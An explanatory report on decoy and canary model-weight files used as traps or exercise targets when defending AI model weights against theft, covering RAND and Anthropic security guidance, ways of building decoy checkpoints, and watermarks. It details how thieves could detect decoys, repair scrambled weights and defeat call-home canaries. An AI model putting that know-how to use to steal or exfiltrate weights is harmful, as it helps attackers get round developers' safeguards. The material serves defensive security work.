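# Decoy and canary model weights as targets in security exercises

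## What are decoy and canary weights, and why would a security exercise use them?

Decoy weights are worthless files that an AI developer makes to look like one of its valuable models. Canary weights are files that no legitimate user has reason to touch, with an alarm that goes off when someone reads, copies or loads them. Security teams can use such files in a planned exercise, where authorised attackers try to steal a stand-in instead of the real model. Teams can also leave the files in place as a trap for real thieves. Little has been published about either practice. Most claims about fake weights are based on analogy with fake passwords, documents and servers, which computer security has used for decades.

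### Weights, checkpoints and where they sit

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A language model starts with billions of more or less random weights, and training repeatedly adjusts them on text to improve the model's predictions. The trained weights hold most of what the model can do. Developers save them in a checkpoint, which is a file or, more often, a set of files. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up a terabyte, and the largest models need several. A thief might settle for a smaller, less precise copy. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights, pointed out that models still perform decently at four bits per weight, which would shrink that terabyte to 250 gigabytes.

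Someone who steals a checkpoint avoids nearly all the cost of making it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The thief also needs computers and the model's architecture, which describes how the weights fit together, but may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Once the thief has a working copy, the developer cannot monitor or restrict what it does. RAND counted at least one and arguably two permanent leaks of leading models, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

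A developer can't keep a model's weights locked in one place, because it has to use them. RAND listed five settings in which models need protection: training, research on finished models, the developer's own internal use, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and installations where a separate organisation runs the model itself. Each tends to produce copies. Training runs save checkpoints so that a crash doesn't wipe out weeks of work. Servers load the weights into memory to answer questions, and backups add more copies. Some copies sit in other companies' data centres. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as places where customers can use its Claude models, and two of Amazon's classified clouds for a version it makes for national security work.

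An access path is the chain of accounts, machines, keys and software interfaces that leads to a copy of the weights. Exfiltration is getting the data out. RAND sorts its advice into five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. Even the second level accounts for researchers who may have put untracked copies on separate servers, and the developer has to block such copies or search for them. The third level allows only a small number of centrally managed locations, because an attacker who can steal one poorly guarded copy doesn't need the others.

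### Who takes part in an exercise

In this kind of security exercise, authorised people attack an organisation much as a criminal would, to find out how far they get and who notices. The attackers, called testers or the red team, may be employees, an outside firm or an AI agent. RAND's third level calls for an elite external team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and an employee's credentials, so that it can also play a disloyal member of staff.

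The defenders, or blue team, work against them by watching the monitoring systems and responding to attacks. Defenders often get no warning, since people watch more closely when they expect an attack. A few people, called the control group, know which events belong to the exercise. If an alarm goes off, they can say whether the testers caused it. If the cause is a real intruder, they can call off the exercise.

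### Honeytokens, canaries, decoys and watermarks

A honeytoken is any planted piece of data whose use reveals an intruder. For example, *Burn After Writing*, on the personal blog lopes.id, describes a design for a decoy AI assistant. The language model inside it contains no secrets, but a separate program between the model and the user adds a false password to some of the replies. No employee has any reason to try that password, so a login attempt with it means that somebody has been snooping. This is one person's design and doesn't show that the method works.

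People used decoy files against intruders before the term "honeytoken" existed. In the late 1980s Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who looked after computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, was trying to trace an intruder who never stayed connected long enough. Stoll filled an account with bogus documents about an invented missile-defence project, and the intruder stayed connected to read them. He told the story in *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989). The term "honeytoken" is usually credited to Augusto Paes de Barros, who used it in 2003 in an online discussion of honeypots, which are decoy computer systems that attract and monitor attackers. Lance Spitzner, who had founded a research group on honeypots, popularised it the same year in an essay, which explained that a honeytoken is a honeypot that isn't a computer.

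A canary checkpoint is a honeytoken in the form of a model, named after the birds that miners carried to warn them of gas. In one example, AI security testers at the chip maker NVIDIA and a cadet from the United States Military Academy prototyped model canaries that alert the owner when an unauthorised user accesses them. NVIDIA describes them as easy to implement and free of maintenance, and recommends them for the risk that remains after a company has put preventive controls in place. These are the makers' own claims about a prototype, and they are better evidence of how little effort the canaries take than of how many thieves they would catch.

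A decoy checkpoint is one whose loss would not matter. For example, a developer could take a model that anyone can download, give it the name of an unreleased flagship, and save it in the same format and folder structure as the real one. A watermark, by contrast, is a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise a copy. The owner might shift many of the weights in a secret pattern, by amounts too small to change the model's answers. If a suspiciously good model turns up on a download site two years later, the owner can check it for the pattern, but the watermark does not alert the owner when the theft happens.

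One file can be both a decoy and a canary. RAND suggests putting a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has access to, with an alert that fires if anyone opens the files. The copy is a decoy because it is worthless and a canary because opening it sets off the alert. A decoy used in an exercise may have no alarm of its own, and there are good reasons to leave one out.

### A target for testers or a trap for thieves

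The fake copy in RAND's example is a trap. No program or employee has a legitimate reason to open it, so a single access is enough to justify waking somebody up. The server in the example is deliberately "not properly secured" because bait has to be easier to reach than the thing it protects. The trap also depends on secrecy inside the company as well as outside, so RAND wants most employees not to know, or be able to find out, which honeypots are in use, since the thief may be one of them.

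Defenders can also use decoys to gather intelligence. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of decoy AI agents and supporting infrastructure that the company deployed to learn how real attackers probe and exploit AI systems. Because it covers only agents and servers, it provides no evidence on whether anyone would fall for a fake checkpoint.

A target for testers needs nearly the opposite qualities. Suppose the testers find RAND's unsecured server and copy the fake weights, and the defenders detect them within two minutes. Despite this apparent success, the testers would have learned nothing about the barriers protecting the real model, because they got in through an opening the developer left on purpose. The defenders responded to a tripwire alert, which fires only when somebody touches a planted decoy. The production alerts, which come from the monitoring that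 guards the real weights, may never have fired, so nobody would know whether they work.

A target should behave like the real weights in every respect that the exercise is meant to test. The ideal is a matched decoy, which the developer stores, encrypts, uses and monitors exactly as it does the real weights, with the same permissions. Size matters too. One interface that RAND outlines for researchers lets out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 285 years to extract, while a 100-megabyte dummy would take under eleven days. Testers who stole the dummy would have beaten a limit that was never designed to protect such a small file.

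A matched decoy makes a good target because ordinary jobs read it every day, as they read the real file. This also makes it a bad trap, since one more read is not suspicious. A developer that wants to catch intruders and test its defences is probably better off with two sets of files, with the control group keeping track of both.

### Why not steal the real weights?

A successful test on the real weights creates another copy of them, which is bad even when the testers are friendly. RAND's third security level requires several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, to approve each full copy, and would let only 20 people make copies. Testers who take the checkpoint break these rules. Their copy then sits on machines that the developer doesn't guard. They can promise to delete it, but it is hard to prove that every trace is gone, and if someone steals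 it from them first, the leak can't be undone.

The testers may also have no right to hold the real weights. RAND's fourth level bars third parties from any access to the weights or to the protected system around them. Yet the same levels also require skilled outside testers, who at level three can ask for almost any access that would let them test another part of the system. RAND's text does not discuss stand-ins as a way to reconcile these requirements, but they would be one, since an outside firm could carry out a theft from start to finish without holding anything the rule protects.

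A stand-in also lets testers carry out the last steps of a theft. Without one, careful testers stop before copying the file, take a screenshot to show that they had the access to copy it, and write it up. That is enough for many purposes, but it leaves untested the steps at which some developers are counting most on their defenses. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the security measures introduced with Claude Opus 4, describes limits on the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. The company called the limits preliminary, but expected them to become tight enough over time that a thief who had already broken into much of the system would still find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. Testers who never try to take a file out can't check whether the limits achieve this.

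Instead of a decoy, testers could use a small fragment of the real checkpoint. RAND doubted that 1 percent of a model's weights would be of much use to anyone, but warned that this might change, and that a quarter of the weights could already give a thief dangerous capabilities if the model consists of partly separate expert networks, as many do. Unlike a decoy, a fragment is protected by the real access controls, so testers need the real keys to reach it. But copying something so small is a poor test of whether anyone would notice a terabyte being moved, and it gives testers access to the genuine file, which the ban on third parties was meant to prevent. Testers could also send a terabyte of meaningless data through the company's outbound connections, which would test the defences against data leaving but not those against an attacker getting in. A decoy is most useful when the developer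 wants to rehearse the whole theft at full size, and only to the extent that it resembles the real weights.

### What RAND and Anthropic have recommended

The most specific public recommendation is RAND's. Its third security level, meant to withstand criminal syndicates and malicious insiders, includes the "placement of effective honeypots", such as a fake copy of the weights. The stated purpose is to make the security team more likely to detect an intrusion and respond before the harm is irreversible. RAND also notes that honeypots are controversial and that many experts believe they are ineffective, but it gives no reasons and doesn't say how many of its 32 interviewees held this view. The fourth level, meant to withstand the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, raises the requirement to "high-quality and heavily monitored honeypots".

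The fourth level also includes attempts to steal the weights, listed separately under risk assessments as "weight exfiltration attempts". In the automated form, the developer puts software inside the protected system that holds the weights, and the software repeatedly tries to replicate itself and contact a machine on the internet. RAND notes that some people call this blue-dye testing. As described, it tests whether the network is isolated, so despite the name, the software doesn't need to carry any weights. In the manual form, a team starts at the server or secure environment where the weights are, looks for creative ways to get information out, and addresses the routes it finds. Because the team starts inside, the exercise doesn't test how an intruder would get in.

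Neither entry mentions dummy weights. In RAND's scheme, the fake copy serves only as a trap, and RAND doesn't specify what testers should practise stealing. It did not propose combining the two by having testers rehearse a complete theft on a fake copy. RAND also described its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and found that experts disagreed more about the upper levels than the lower ones. All of this advice comes from interviews and workshops with experts, not from experiments with fake weights.

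Anthropic (2023) made an early public commitment among developers to using honeypots. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the precautions the company would take as its models grew more dangerous, included this sentence in the security measures for its third safety level: "Effective honeypots should be set up to detect attacks." Anthropic explained that the list previewed RAND's report, which had not yet come out, so the two shouldn't count as independent support for honeypots. Anthropic did not say what the honeypots should contain.

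When Anthropic activated that third level in May 2025, it named honeypots again, as an example of the "deception technology" that it listed among its monitoring measures and said helped identify threats early. They get one sentence, in a part of the report that only briefly summarises familiar practices, and fake weights aren't mentioned. Anthropic's February 2026 list of ten notable controls for weight security includes limits on outgoing data, approval by a second employee, and restrictions on where in the cloud anyone can write the weights, but not honeypots. The company also explained that it had found the lists of required controls in earlier editions of its policy too rigid, so the sentence from 2023 is better read as history than as a current commitment.

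The honeypots may still be in place even though the list omits them. It covers only notable controls, parts of the surrounding text are redacted for public safety, and a trap loses some of its value when its owner discloses it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, devotes separate sections to periodic risk reports and to a roadmap of planned improvements. The roadmap sets a goal of July 1, 2027 for a major hardening of Anthropic's internal systems against attempts to compromise its weights.

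No published account seems to describe an exercise in which testers tried to steal decoy weights. Anthropic comes closest in its 2025 report, where it says that outside testers simulate attacks and look for weaknesses that could compromise the protection of its weights, but it doesn't say what they may take if they succeed. The lack of published accounts is only weak evidence that developers don't run such exercises. A developer that did would have good reason to keep the details private, because describing its decoys would help intruders recognise them.

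## How is a convincing decoy checkpoint made?

The work needed to make a decoy checkpoint for a theft exercise depends on how closely the thief will look. Someone who lists the contents of a folder sees only names, sizes and dates. Someone who opens a file can read which layers it contains, and a thief with enough hardware can load the model and ask it questions. Designers of decoy servers classify them in a similar way. *OllamaDrama* (2026), which describes a decoy for measuring attacks on exposed language-model servers, distinguishes low-interaction decoys that imitate the basic structure of a service, medium-interaction decoys with some working parts, and high-interaction decoys that offer the full system.

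Nobody seems to have published such a scale for weights. *Let Them Steal* (2026) surveys machine-learning honeypots, but the ones it covers deal with people who copy a model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, rather than people who steal the file. The case for one sort of decoy checkpoint over another therefore rests on how checkpoint files work, experiments with damaged or disguised weights, and arithmetic, rather than on tests of whether thieves fell for the decoys.

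### From an empty file to a retired model

The simplest decoy is an empty file with a tempting name. It takes a minute to make and leaks nothing, provided the name is invented. Anyone who checks its size will know it is fake, but it may still work as a trap, because an intruder might open it to find out what it is. *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, 2009) argues that, for fake files on office computers, the contents matter less than the name if opening the file sets off the alert. An empty file is nearly useless as a target for testers, since there is no data to copy out.

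A file of random bytes can match the size of a real checkpoint in a folder listing. A computer can generate one about as fast as its disks can write, and a thief gains nothing from it. Random bytes also can't be compressed without loss, so testers have to move the whole file, whereas a file of zeros would shrink to almost nothing. If the developer encrypts its real checkpoints, random bytes are more convincing, because a well-encrypted file also looks random to anyone without the key. A thief who has the key can detect the decoy immediately, since the file has no list of layers and the software that loads models rejects it. Adding a valid list isn't enough. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format for weights, random bytes produce absurdly large and small values, and about one in 256 is not a finite number.

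A better fake has a proper list of layers and fills each with random numbers that have the same average and spread as the corresponding layer of a trained model. The file loads and runs, but the model produces gibberish. Making it probably takes an engineer a few days, mostly to get the layout right. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the random numbers are of little use to a thief. In one experiment, a model with random weights was trained on a billion tokens of text, as a thief might do to repair a damaged copy. It then scored 25.6 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, which is about what guessing would get. However, if the fake copies the real model's layout, a thief learns the real architecture, one of the things RAND thought a thief would need.

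The developer could instead take an open-weight model and give it a false name. This decoy can hold a conversation, and it no longer has to be small. The trillion-weight Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral AI, has been available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face since 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. A thief who takes the decoy gets nothing that wasn't already free. The developer pays for a download, storage and perhaps some further training, so that the model's answers don't identify it as Mistral's. The developer should also check the licence, because Mistral allows further training and commercial use of Large 4 but requires a separate licence from anyone who offers it to others as a service. Its predecessor, Mistral Large 3, has 675 billion weights and comes under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025)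 explains.

This decoy's weakness is that the original is public. Hugging Face displays the SHA-256 fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, for one piece of a model that gghfez uploaded as *Mistral-Large-Ties / model-00004-of-00051.safetensors*. A thief can compute the same code for a stolen file and compare the two. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint and defeats a simple lookup, but comparing the weights themselves might still reveal the source.

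A model that the developer trains itself has no public original. Fully training a full-size one would be very expensive. Gerke reported in *Large 4* that Mistral used 3,800 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips to train Large 4. A small model is affordable but too small to test limits on outgoing data. The developer could instead train a full-size model on very little text. Training cost grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so based on the $78 million that RAND cited for GPT-4, a hundredth of the training would cost about $780,000, which is still a lot for a decoy. A leak would also reveal the developer's architecture and its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the fragments a model reads. It would reveal any private text the model had memorised, unless the developer trained it only on public text.

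Most retired models are unsuitable as decoys, even though they have the right size and a real history and cost only their storage. If a company never released the weights of its retired flagship, a thief who takes them gets a working model, and perhaps an ancestor of the current one. The exceptions are models whose weights were already public. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025), for example, has a deprecation date of 31 October 2026, and the theft of a copy would do no harm because anyone could already download the weights.

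### Why shuffled or altered real weights are a poor choice

A developer could make a decoy by scrambling the real weights, which are the most realistic material available. It could put the layers in the wrong order, rearrange the columns within them, or add noise. The resulting file resembles a trained model but doesn't work properly, although a thief can repair it.

Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, solved a puzzle of this sort set by the trading firm Jane Street. The firm had split a network into 97 unlabeled layers: an input layer and an output layer from each of 48 blocks, plus a final output layer. These could be arranged in about 10^122 ways. Park avoided searching through them by using a pattern that training leaves in each block. Multiplying a block's two layers together gives a matrix with unusually large values along its diagonal. Park scored every possible pair for this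 pattern. The correct pairs scored at least 1.76 and the wrong ones at most 0.58, so every pair was matched correctly.

Park made a rough first guess at the order of the blocks, based on how much each one changes its input, then swapped neighbouring blocks and kept each swap that brought the network's answers closer to the original's. After 122 swaps the order was exactly right. The network had only about 450,000 weights, and Park had 10,000 examples of the original's answers. Someone with a shuffled language model would not have those, but could check how well each arrangement predicts ordinary text. Each check would take much more computation on a model with a trillion weights, and nobody has shown the method working at that scale.

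A thief may get some use out of a model with shuffled layers without restoring their order. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, ran Meta's 2023 language model Llama 2 with its middle layers in random order and no further training. Its scores fell gradually as they shuffled more layers, with the largest drops in mathematics and abstract reasoning. The first and last few layers were much less replaceable than the middle ones.

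Damaging a real model's weights is not a safe way to make a decoy either. Brown and colleagues compressed a model of 1.5 billion weights from the usual 16 bits per weight to 1.15, losing most of the detail. They then trained it on the same billion tokens they had given the random weights, about 0.01 percent of the model's original training text. It scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, against 56.5 for the undamaged model. A checkpoint with some added noise or crudely rounded weights is therefore likely to be nearly as useful as the original to a thief willing to retrain it.

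The same researchers tested a subtler disguise that changes the numbers in a model's attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other, without changing the model's answers. It multiplies one set of weights by a matrix and a matching set by the matrix's inverse, so the two changes cancel out. The researchers could undo enough of this to restore one layer with a few dozen steps of training. Recovering a whole model was much harder, so their result casts doubt on such disguises but doesn't completely break them.

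Researchers have tried stronger disguises to protect models that run on customers' devices. A secure chip stores a secret, the rest of the device can access only altered weights, and the chip corrects the results. Early schemes rearranged the columns of each layer and multiplied them by secret factors. After an attack called ArrowMatch defeated these schemes, ArrowCloak added a secret mask to resist it. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports a way to break ArrowCloak. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) also broke it, along with two other published schemes. None of the alterations fully hid the direction of each column, meaning the proportions between its numbers. By comparing these directions with those in a related public model, they could rebuild a close copy of the protected model.

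The attacker in Zhou and colleagues' study had advantages that a thief at a leading laboratory might lack. The hidden model was fine-tuned from a public one, and the attacker saw several differently altered copies and could collect some of the hidden model's answers. A model with no public relative would be harder to reconstruct. Zhou and colleagues also designed a disguise that withstood their attack, but they didn't test it against an attack adapted to it and don't claim that it is secure in general.

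These schemes had to keep the model running quickly, but a decoy doesn't have to run at all, so a developer could scramble the real weights much more thoroughly. However, a thief can use any structure that survives the scrambling and makes the file more realistic than random numbers. If no structure survives, the developer could have used random numbers to the same effect, without making another copy of the real weights.

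### The files around the weights

Engineers rarely see a checkpoint as a single file. For example, in *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, JackCloudman added a model to Hugging Face with its weights in 51 pieces, along with a 462-line description, a configuration file, default settings for generating text, a standard instruction to the model, and an 802-line index. A thief who finds two terabytes of weights without such files has reason to suspect a decoy.

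In safetensors, a widely used format, each piece of the checkpoint begins with a header that gives the name, shape, number format and position of every layer it contains. The index records which piece holds which layer. The configuration file gives the number of layers and their width, and the tokenizer's vocabulary has to fit the layer that turns fragments of text into numbers. The shapes in the headers, multiplied by the bytes per weight, must add up to the size of the files. These details will agree if the developer generates everything with one script, but editing an old folder by hand will probably leave a contradiction. A thief can check for contradictions without running the model.

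The file format can also reveal a decoy. The prototype in NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* uses pickle, an older format that can run hidden code when someone loads the file. NVIDIA prefers safetensors for ordinary use because of that risk. A lone pickle file among safetensors files would stand out, and a security scanner might flag it before any thief found it.

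A training run saves its progress at intervals, so a real model usually has a sequence of earlier versions, each only slightly different from the one before. Unrelated files of random numbers lack this pattern. The simplest way to make a believable sequence is to actually train a small model or an open-weight one and keep every saved version. The dates should follow the pace of the supposed run, with gaps where it crashed. The logs should show the error falling over time, with step numbers that match the names of the saved versions. Copying logs from a genuine run is quicker but can leak the names of machines and datasets, so the developer has to edit them carefully or produce new ones.

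A convincing decoy also needs references to it in other files. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4* includes a command for running a compressed version of the model. The command names the model, splits it across eight chips, limits the length of text it can handle, and specifies its tokenizer and configuration formats. Inside a company, such commands sit in deployment settings, next to storage locations and account permissions, and intruders read these files to find the valuable model. A supposed flagship model that no service refers to looks suspicious, but each reference the developer adds could also lead an honest employee to run the decoy.

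The most elaborate decoy serves answers. *InferD* (2026), a framework for decoy AI servers, uses no live model because one would cost money to run and vary in speed, which an attacker can measure. A live model would also give answers that researchers can't reproduce, and attackers could abuse it. *InferD* acknowledges that a real model may suit other kinds of study. The tradeoff differs for a checkpoint, because the ordinary jobs that read a matched decoy can run on internal machines, where strangers can't send it requests.

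### Size and storage costs

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights. They take up 2.1 terabytes at two bytes each and about 0.5 terabytes at half a byte each. Developers use both formats, as well as a one-byte format. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* describes the previous model in all three, and only the two-byte version needs more than one server. A half-byte decoy is a fair stand-in only if the real model exists in that format and is stored in a similar place.

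Files saved during training are larger still because they also contain what the training program needs to resume. Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps two extra numbers for each weight. At four bytes each, these add 8.4 terabytes to the 2.1. The costs below assume ordinary cloud storage at two US cents per gigabyte per month, which is in the usual range.

| What the developer stores | Size | Cost per month |
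|---|---|---|
| One copy at half a byte per weight | 0.525 TB | $10.50 |
| One copy at one byte per weight | 1.05 TB | $21 |
| One copy at two bytes per weight | 2.1 TB | $42 |
| One training checkpoint with Adam's extra numbers | 10.5 TB | $210 |
| A sequence of 20 such checkpoints | 210 TB | $4,200 |

The fast storage attached to AI chips costs perhaps ten times as much as ordinary storage, and a matched decoy has to be stored there if the real weights are. A full-size copy would cost about $420 a month at that price. Running the decoy would cost far more. According to news.at, all of Mistral's examples for Large 4 use eight graphics processors. At an assumed $3 per processor per hour, running the decoy around the clock would cost about $17,500 a month, more than 400 times the price of ordinary storage. Running it for an hour a day would cost about $720 a month. If the exercise doesn't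 require the model to be loaded, the developer could save most of that with a job that reads the files and discards the data.

### Requirements from decoy documents

Bowen and colleagues at Columbia University listed the properties a decoy document should have and defined most of them mathematically. Their work dealt with fake tax forms, receipts and passwords, so applying it to checkpoints is an analogy.

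To define believability, they imagined giving an attacker two documents, one real and one fake, and asking for the real one. A decoy *d* is perfect if the attacker does no better than a coin toss:

Pr[the attacker picks the real document over *d*] = 1/2

They doubted that anyone could achieve this in practice. Whether a decoy checkpoint is convincing depends on how far the attacker has got. Random bytes can pass for weights while the files are encrypted, but not once the attacker decrypts them. Numbers with realistic statistics may pass a quick inspection and then fail when the attacker runs the model. The definition also allows the attacker to use only what is inside the documents. Someone who steals weights can also check the logs, deployment settings and public fingerprints, so a decoy checkpoint is harder to make convincing.

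They also required decoys to vary, so that knowing some would not help an attacker spot the next. A developer that uses the same open-weight model under five names breaks this rule, because a thief who recognises one copy can recognise them all.

A decoy is enticing if an attacker is as likely to choose it as the things they actually want. In a small trial, Bowen and colleagues gave decoys names such as "stolen passwords" and "credit card", and visitors usually opened them among their first few files. The visitors were strangers who had found login details on web forums, and a professional thief might be warier of a file called "stolen passwords". If a developer names its models after rivers, the decoy should also be named after a river and have a recent date and a plausible size.

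How conspicuous a decoy is differs from how convincing it is. Bowen and colleagues measured conspicuousness by the number of steps needed to bring a file into view, starting at zero for a document on the desktop. A decoy used as a trap can be a few steps away, but one used as a target for testers should take as many steps to reach as the real weights.

Detectability is the probability that touching the decoy sets off an alert, ideally 1. Because any single alarm can fail, Bowen and colleagues planned several, which go off when someone opens a decoy document, when it enters a computer's memory, when it crosses the network, and when someone uses a password from it. A canary checkpoint can have similar alarms, including hidden marks in the file. A matched decoy should have only the alarms that guard the real weights.

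The hardest requirement for checkpoints to meet is that decoys must not interfere with honest work. Formally, legitimate users must be exactly as likely to reach the files they need with the decoys present as without them. Bowen and colleagues wanted a folder's owner to recognise every decoy in it and a thief to recognise none. That may work for one person's documents, but a checkpoint has many users, most of them programs, and the human users may include a malicious employee.

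More realistic decoys can cause mistakes that are harder to notice and more dangerous. If an evaluation job always picks the newest checkpoint in a folder, it could evaluate a decoy with a recent date. A file of random bytes would crash the job and lead somebody to investigate, but an open-weight model would run normally and produce believable scores for the wrong model. In the worst case, a deployment script would then release that model to customers. Backups are a milder nuisance, because a nightly job that copies everything would set off a canary every night. NVIDIA recommends putting canaries where authorised users are unlikely to go, but this helps less with programs that scan every folder.

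To keep decoys from reaching customers, every production server can check a model's fingerprint against an approved list that excludes decoys before loading the model. An intruder who can read the list can also use it to rule out decoys, so the developer has to guard it about as carefully as the weights. Some jobs must be able to load a matched decoy, so the control group can keep a private record of which fingerprints are fake and allow them only on test servers without customers.

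Before relying on a decoy, the developer can leave it in place for a few weeks and record every access, without alerting anyone, to find out which backups, scanners and forgotten scripts open it. The control group can then exclude those programs from the alarm or move the file. But an intruder who takes over an excluded backup account can copy the decoy without setting off the alarm.

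## Can a marked checkpoint report or trace its own theft?

Once a thief has copied a checkpoint to another machine, an alarm on the original folder no longer helps, and the developer depends on something inside the copy. That could be code that contacts the developer when the thief loads the file, or a hidden mark such as a watermark, which is evidence only if a copy turns up.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this practice tainting. Its catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), gives examples that range from passive to active. An organisation can add invented email addresses to a database and learn of a theft when messages arrive at them. It can also hide data in its files so that a search of public sources can find leaked copies, or embed software that "calls home" from wherever the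 files end up. NIST wrote the control for data in general, not for model weights. It also left tainting out of its baselines, the sets of controls that US federal agencies start from, so an organisation has to choose to add it.

### Files that call home

NVIDIA's canary model relies on the fact that pickle files can run hidden code. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object in memory, and one of those instructions can make Python run any code. NVIDIA's testers used this to hide an alarm in the model, the same way criminals hide malware in AI models.

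The developer first asks Thinkst, a company that runs a canary service, for a unique hostname and records where the canary will be stored. A short script then adds code to the model file to look up this hostname in DNS, the system that turns hostnames into numerical addresses. The sample code names the altered file "super_secret_model.pkl" and puts it in cloud storage. When somebody loads the file, the hidden code runs and the model then works as usual. The lookup reaches Thinkst, which alerts the developer. Because every canary has its own hostname, the developer knows which file somebody loaded.

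DNS is a good channel for this because many networks that block other outgoing traffic still let lookups through. However, a lookup usually passes through a server belonging to the thief's internet provider or employer, so the developer may learn only that server's address.

NVIDIA showed how to insert the alarm code but reported no trial in which anyone tried to steal the file. Its printed example appears to be a model from scikit-learn, a library for conventional machine learning, and is less than 500 bytes long. Inserting the alarm in a large language model's checkpoint is harder because safetensors files contain no executable code. The developer could hide it in a Python script beside the weights, since some models need their own scripts, but loading software usually requires the user's permission to run them.

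Even a pickle file may no longer alert the developer. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, the widely used AI library PyTorch has by default refused to run arbitrary code from the files it loads, so a thief with a current version would probably get an error message instead.

A thief can also defeat the alarm by opening the file on a computer with no network connection. Similarly, in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026), Raz, Putrevu and colleagues at New York University note that alarms in canary documents fail when the thief is offline or uses an anonymised connection, or when a service strips active content from the document.

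A thief can also detect the canary by scanning the file before loading it. The code in NVIDIA's example starts with a call to exec, a Python function that runs text as code, and scanners look for such calls. *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (2025) describes a tool that removes embedded code from pickle and PyTorch files before anyone loads them. The paper reports a 100 percent success rate, including on real malware from Hugging Face. The tool is meant to protect honest users from malicious models, but it would also disable a canary.

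Even when the alarm works, it comes late. A thief might copy a checkpoint out in March and not find enough chips to load it until May. The alert would still be useful, because it would show that somebody had access to the developer's files and might go back for the real weights. For most checkpoints, a plain honeytoken, such as a false password in the deployment settings, may be better. It works with any weight format, but only if the thief is curious enough to use it.

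The developer's code also raises a legal question because it runs on somebody else's computer. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A developer could argue that the thief chose to run the file and that a DNS lookup takes almost nothing from the machine, but the law does not seem to be settled. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 but never passed, would have protected code that sends back identifying information after an unauthorised user copies it from the defender's computer.

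The legal risk probably grows with the amount of data the code collects. NVIDIA suggests that canaries could go on to gather details about the machine, which might belong to a university whose server the thief has broken into. In a planned exercise, the developer can largely avoid this risk by getting written permission from the testers and the owners of the computers they use.

### A watermark in the weights

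A watermark needs no code, so it works in a safetensors file. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the basic method, which they believed was the first of its kind. The owner takes a list of weights, *w*, from one layer of the model. The secret key, *X*, is a table of random numbers with one row for each bit of the mark and one column for each weight. To read bit *j*, the owner multiplies each weight by the matching number in row *j* and adds up the results:

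b_j = 1 if Σ_i X_ji w_i ≥ 0, and b_j = 0 otherwise

Suppose three weights are 0.20, −0.10 and 0.40, and the key's row is 1, −1, −1. The sum is 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.10, so the bit is 0. If the owner wants a 1, the weights could change to 0.25, −0.15 and 0.35, which makes the sum 0.05. With hundreds of weights in the sum, each needs to change much less.

The owner makes these changes by adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

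E(w) = E_0(w) + λE_R(w)

E_R(w) = −Σ_j [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)], where y_j = σ(Σ_i X_ji w_i)

Here E_0 measures the model's ordinary mistakes, λ sets the strength of the penalty E_R, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. E_R is small when every sum is well on the correct side of zero. Training therefore favors weights that both perform the task and encode the mark, and a large network has many such sets of weights.

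Uchida and colleagues put a 256-bit mark into one layer of a small image-recognition network. The marked network's error rate was 7.97 percent, compared with 8.04 percent without the mark. When they forced a mark into a finished network without continuing its training, the error rate had risen to 10.57 percent by the time every bit was correct.

A more recent method, *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026), avoids most of that damage in language models. It chooses weights that are likely to stay stable and changes many of them slightly, just enough to push each sum past a safety margin. It repeats a 32-bit mark across many layers and reads each bit by a vote among its copies. The researchers tested it on versions of OPT, an older family of Meta language models, with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. After four marks and three rounds of further training, the smallest model averaged 47.3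 percent on three standard tests, compared with 47.5 percent at the start.

The next table shows how much of each mark survived when researchers altered the model. Guessing would get about 50 percent of the bits right.

| Change to the marked model | Uchida and colleagues, 256 bits | Zhang and colleagues, 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Further training (fine-tuning) | 100% | 100% at normal learning rates, 78% at the highest |
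| Setting many weights to zero (pruning) | 100% after removing the smallest 65% | 84% to 100% after removing a random 60% |
| Reducing weights to 8 bits | Not tested | 100% |
| Reducing weights to 4 bits | Not tested | Just over 90% |
| Adding further marks | 69% to 99.6% after one more | 100% with 12 marks |

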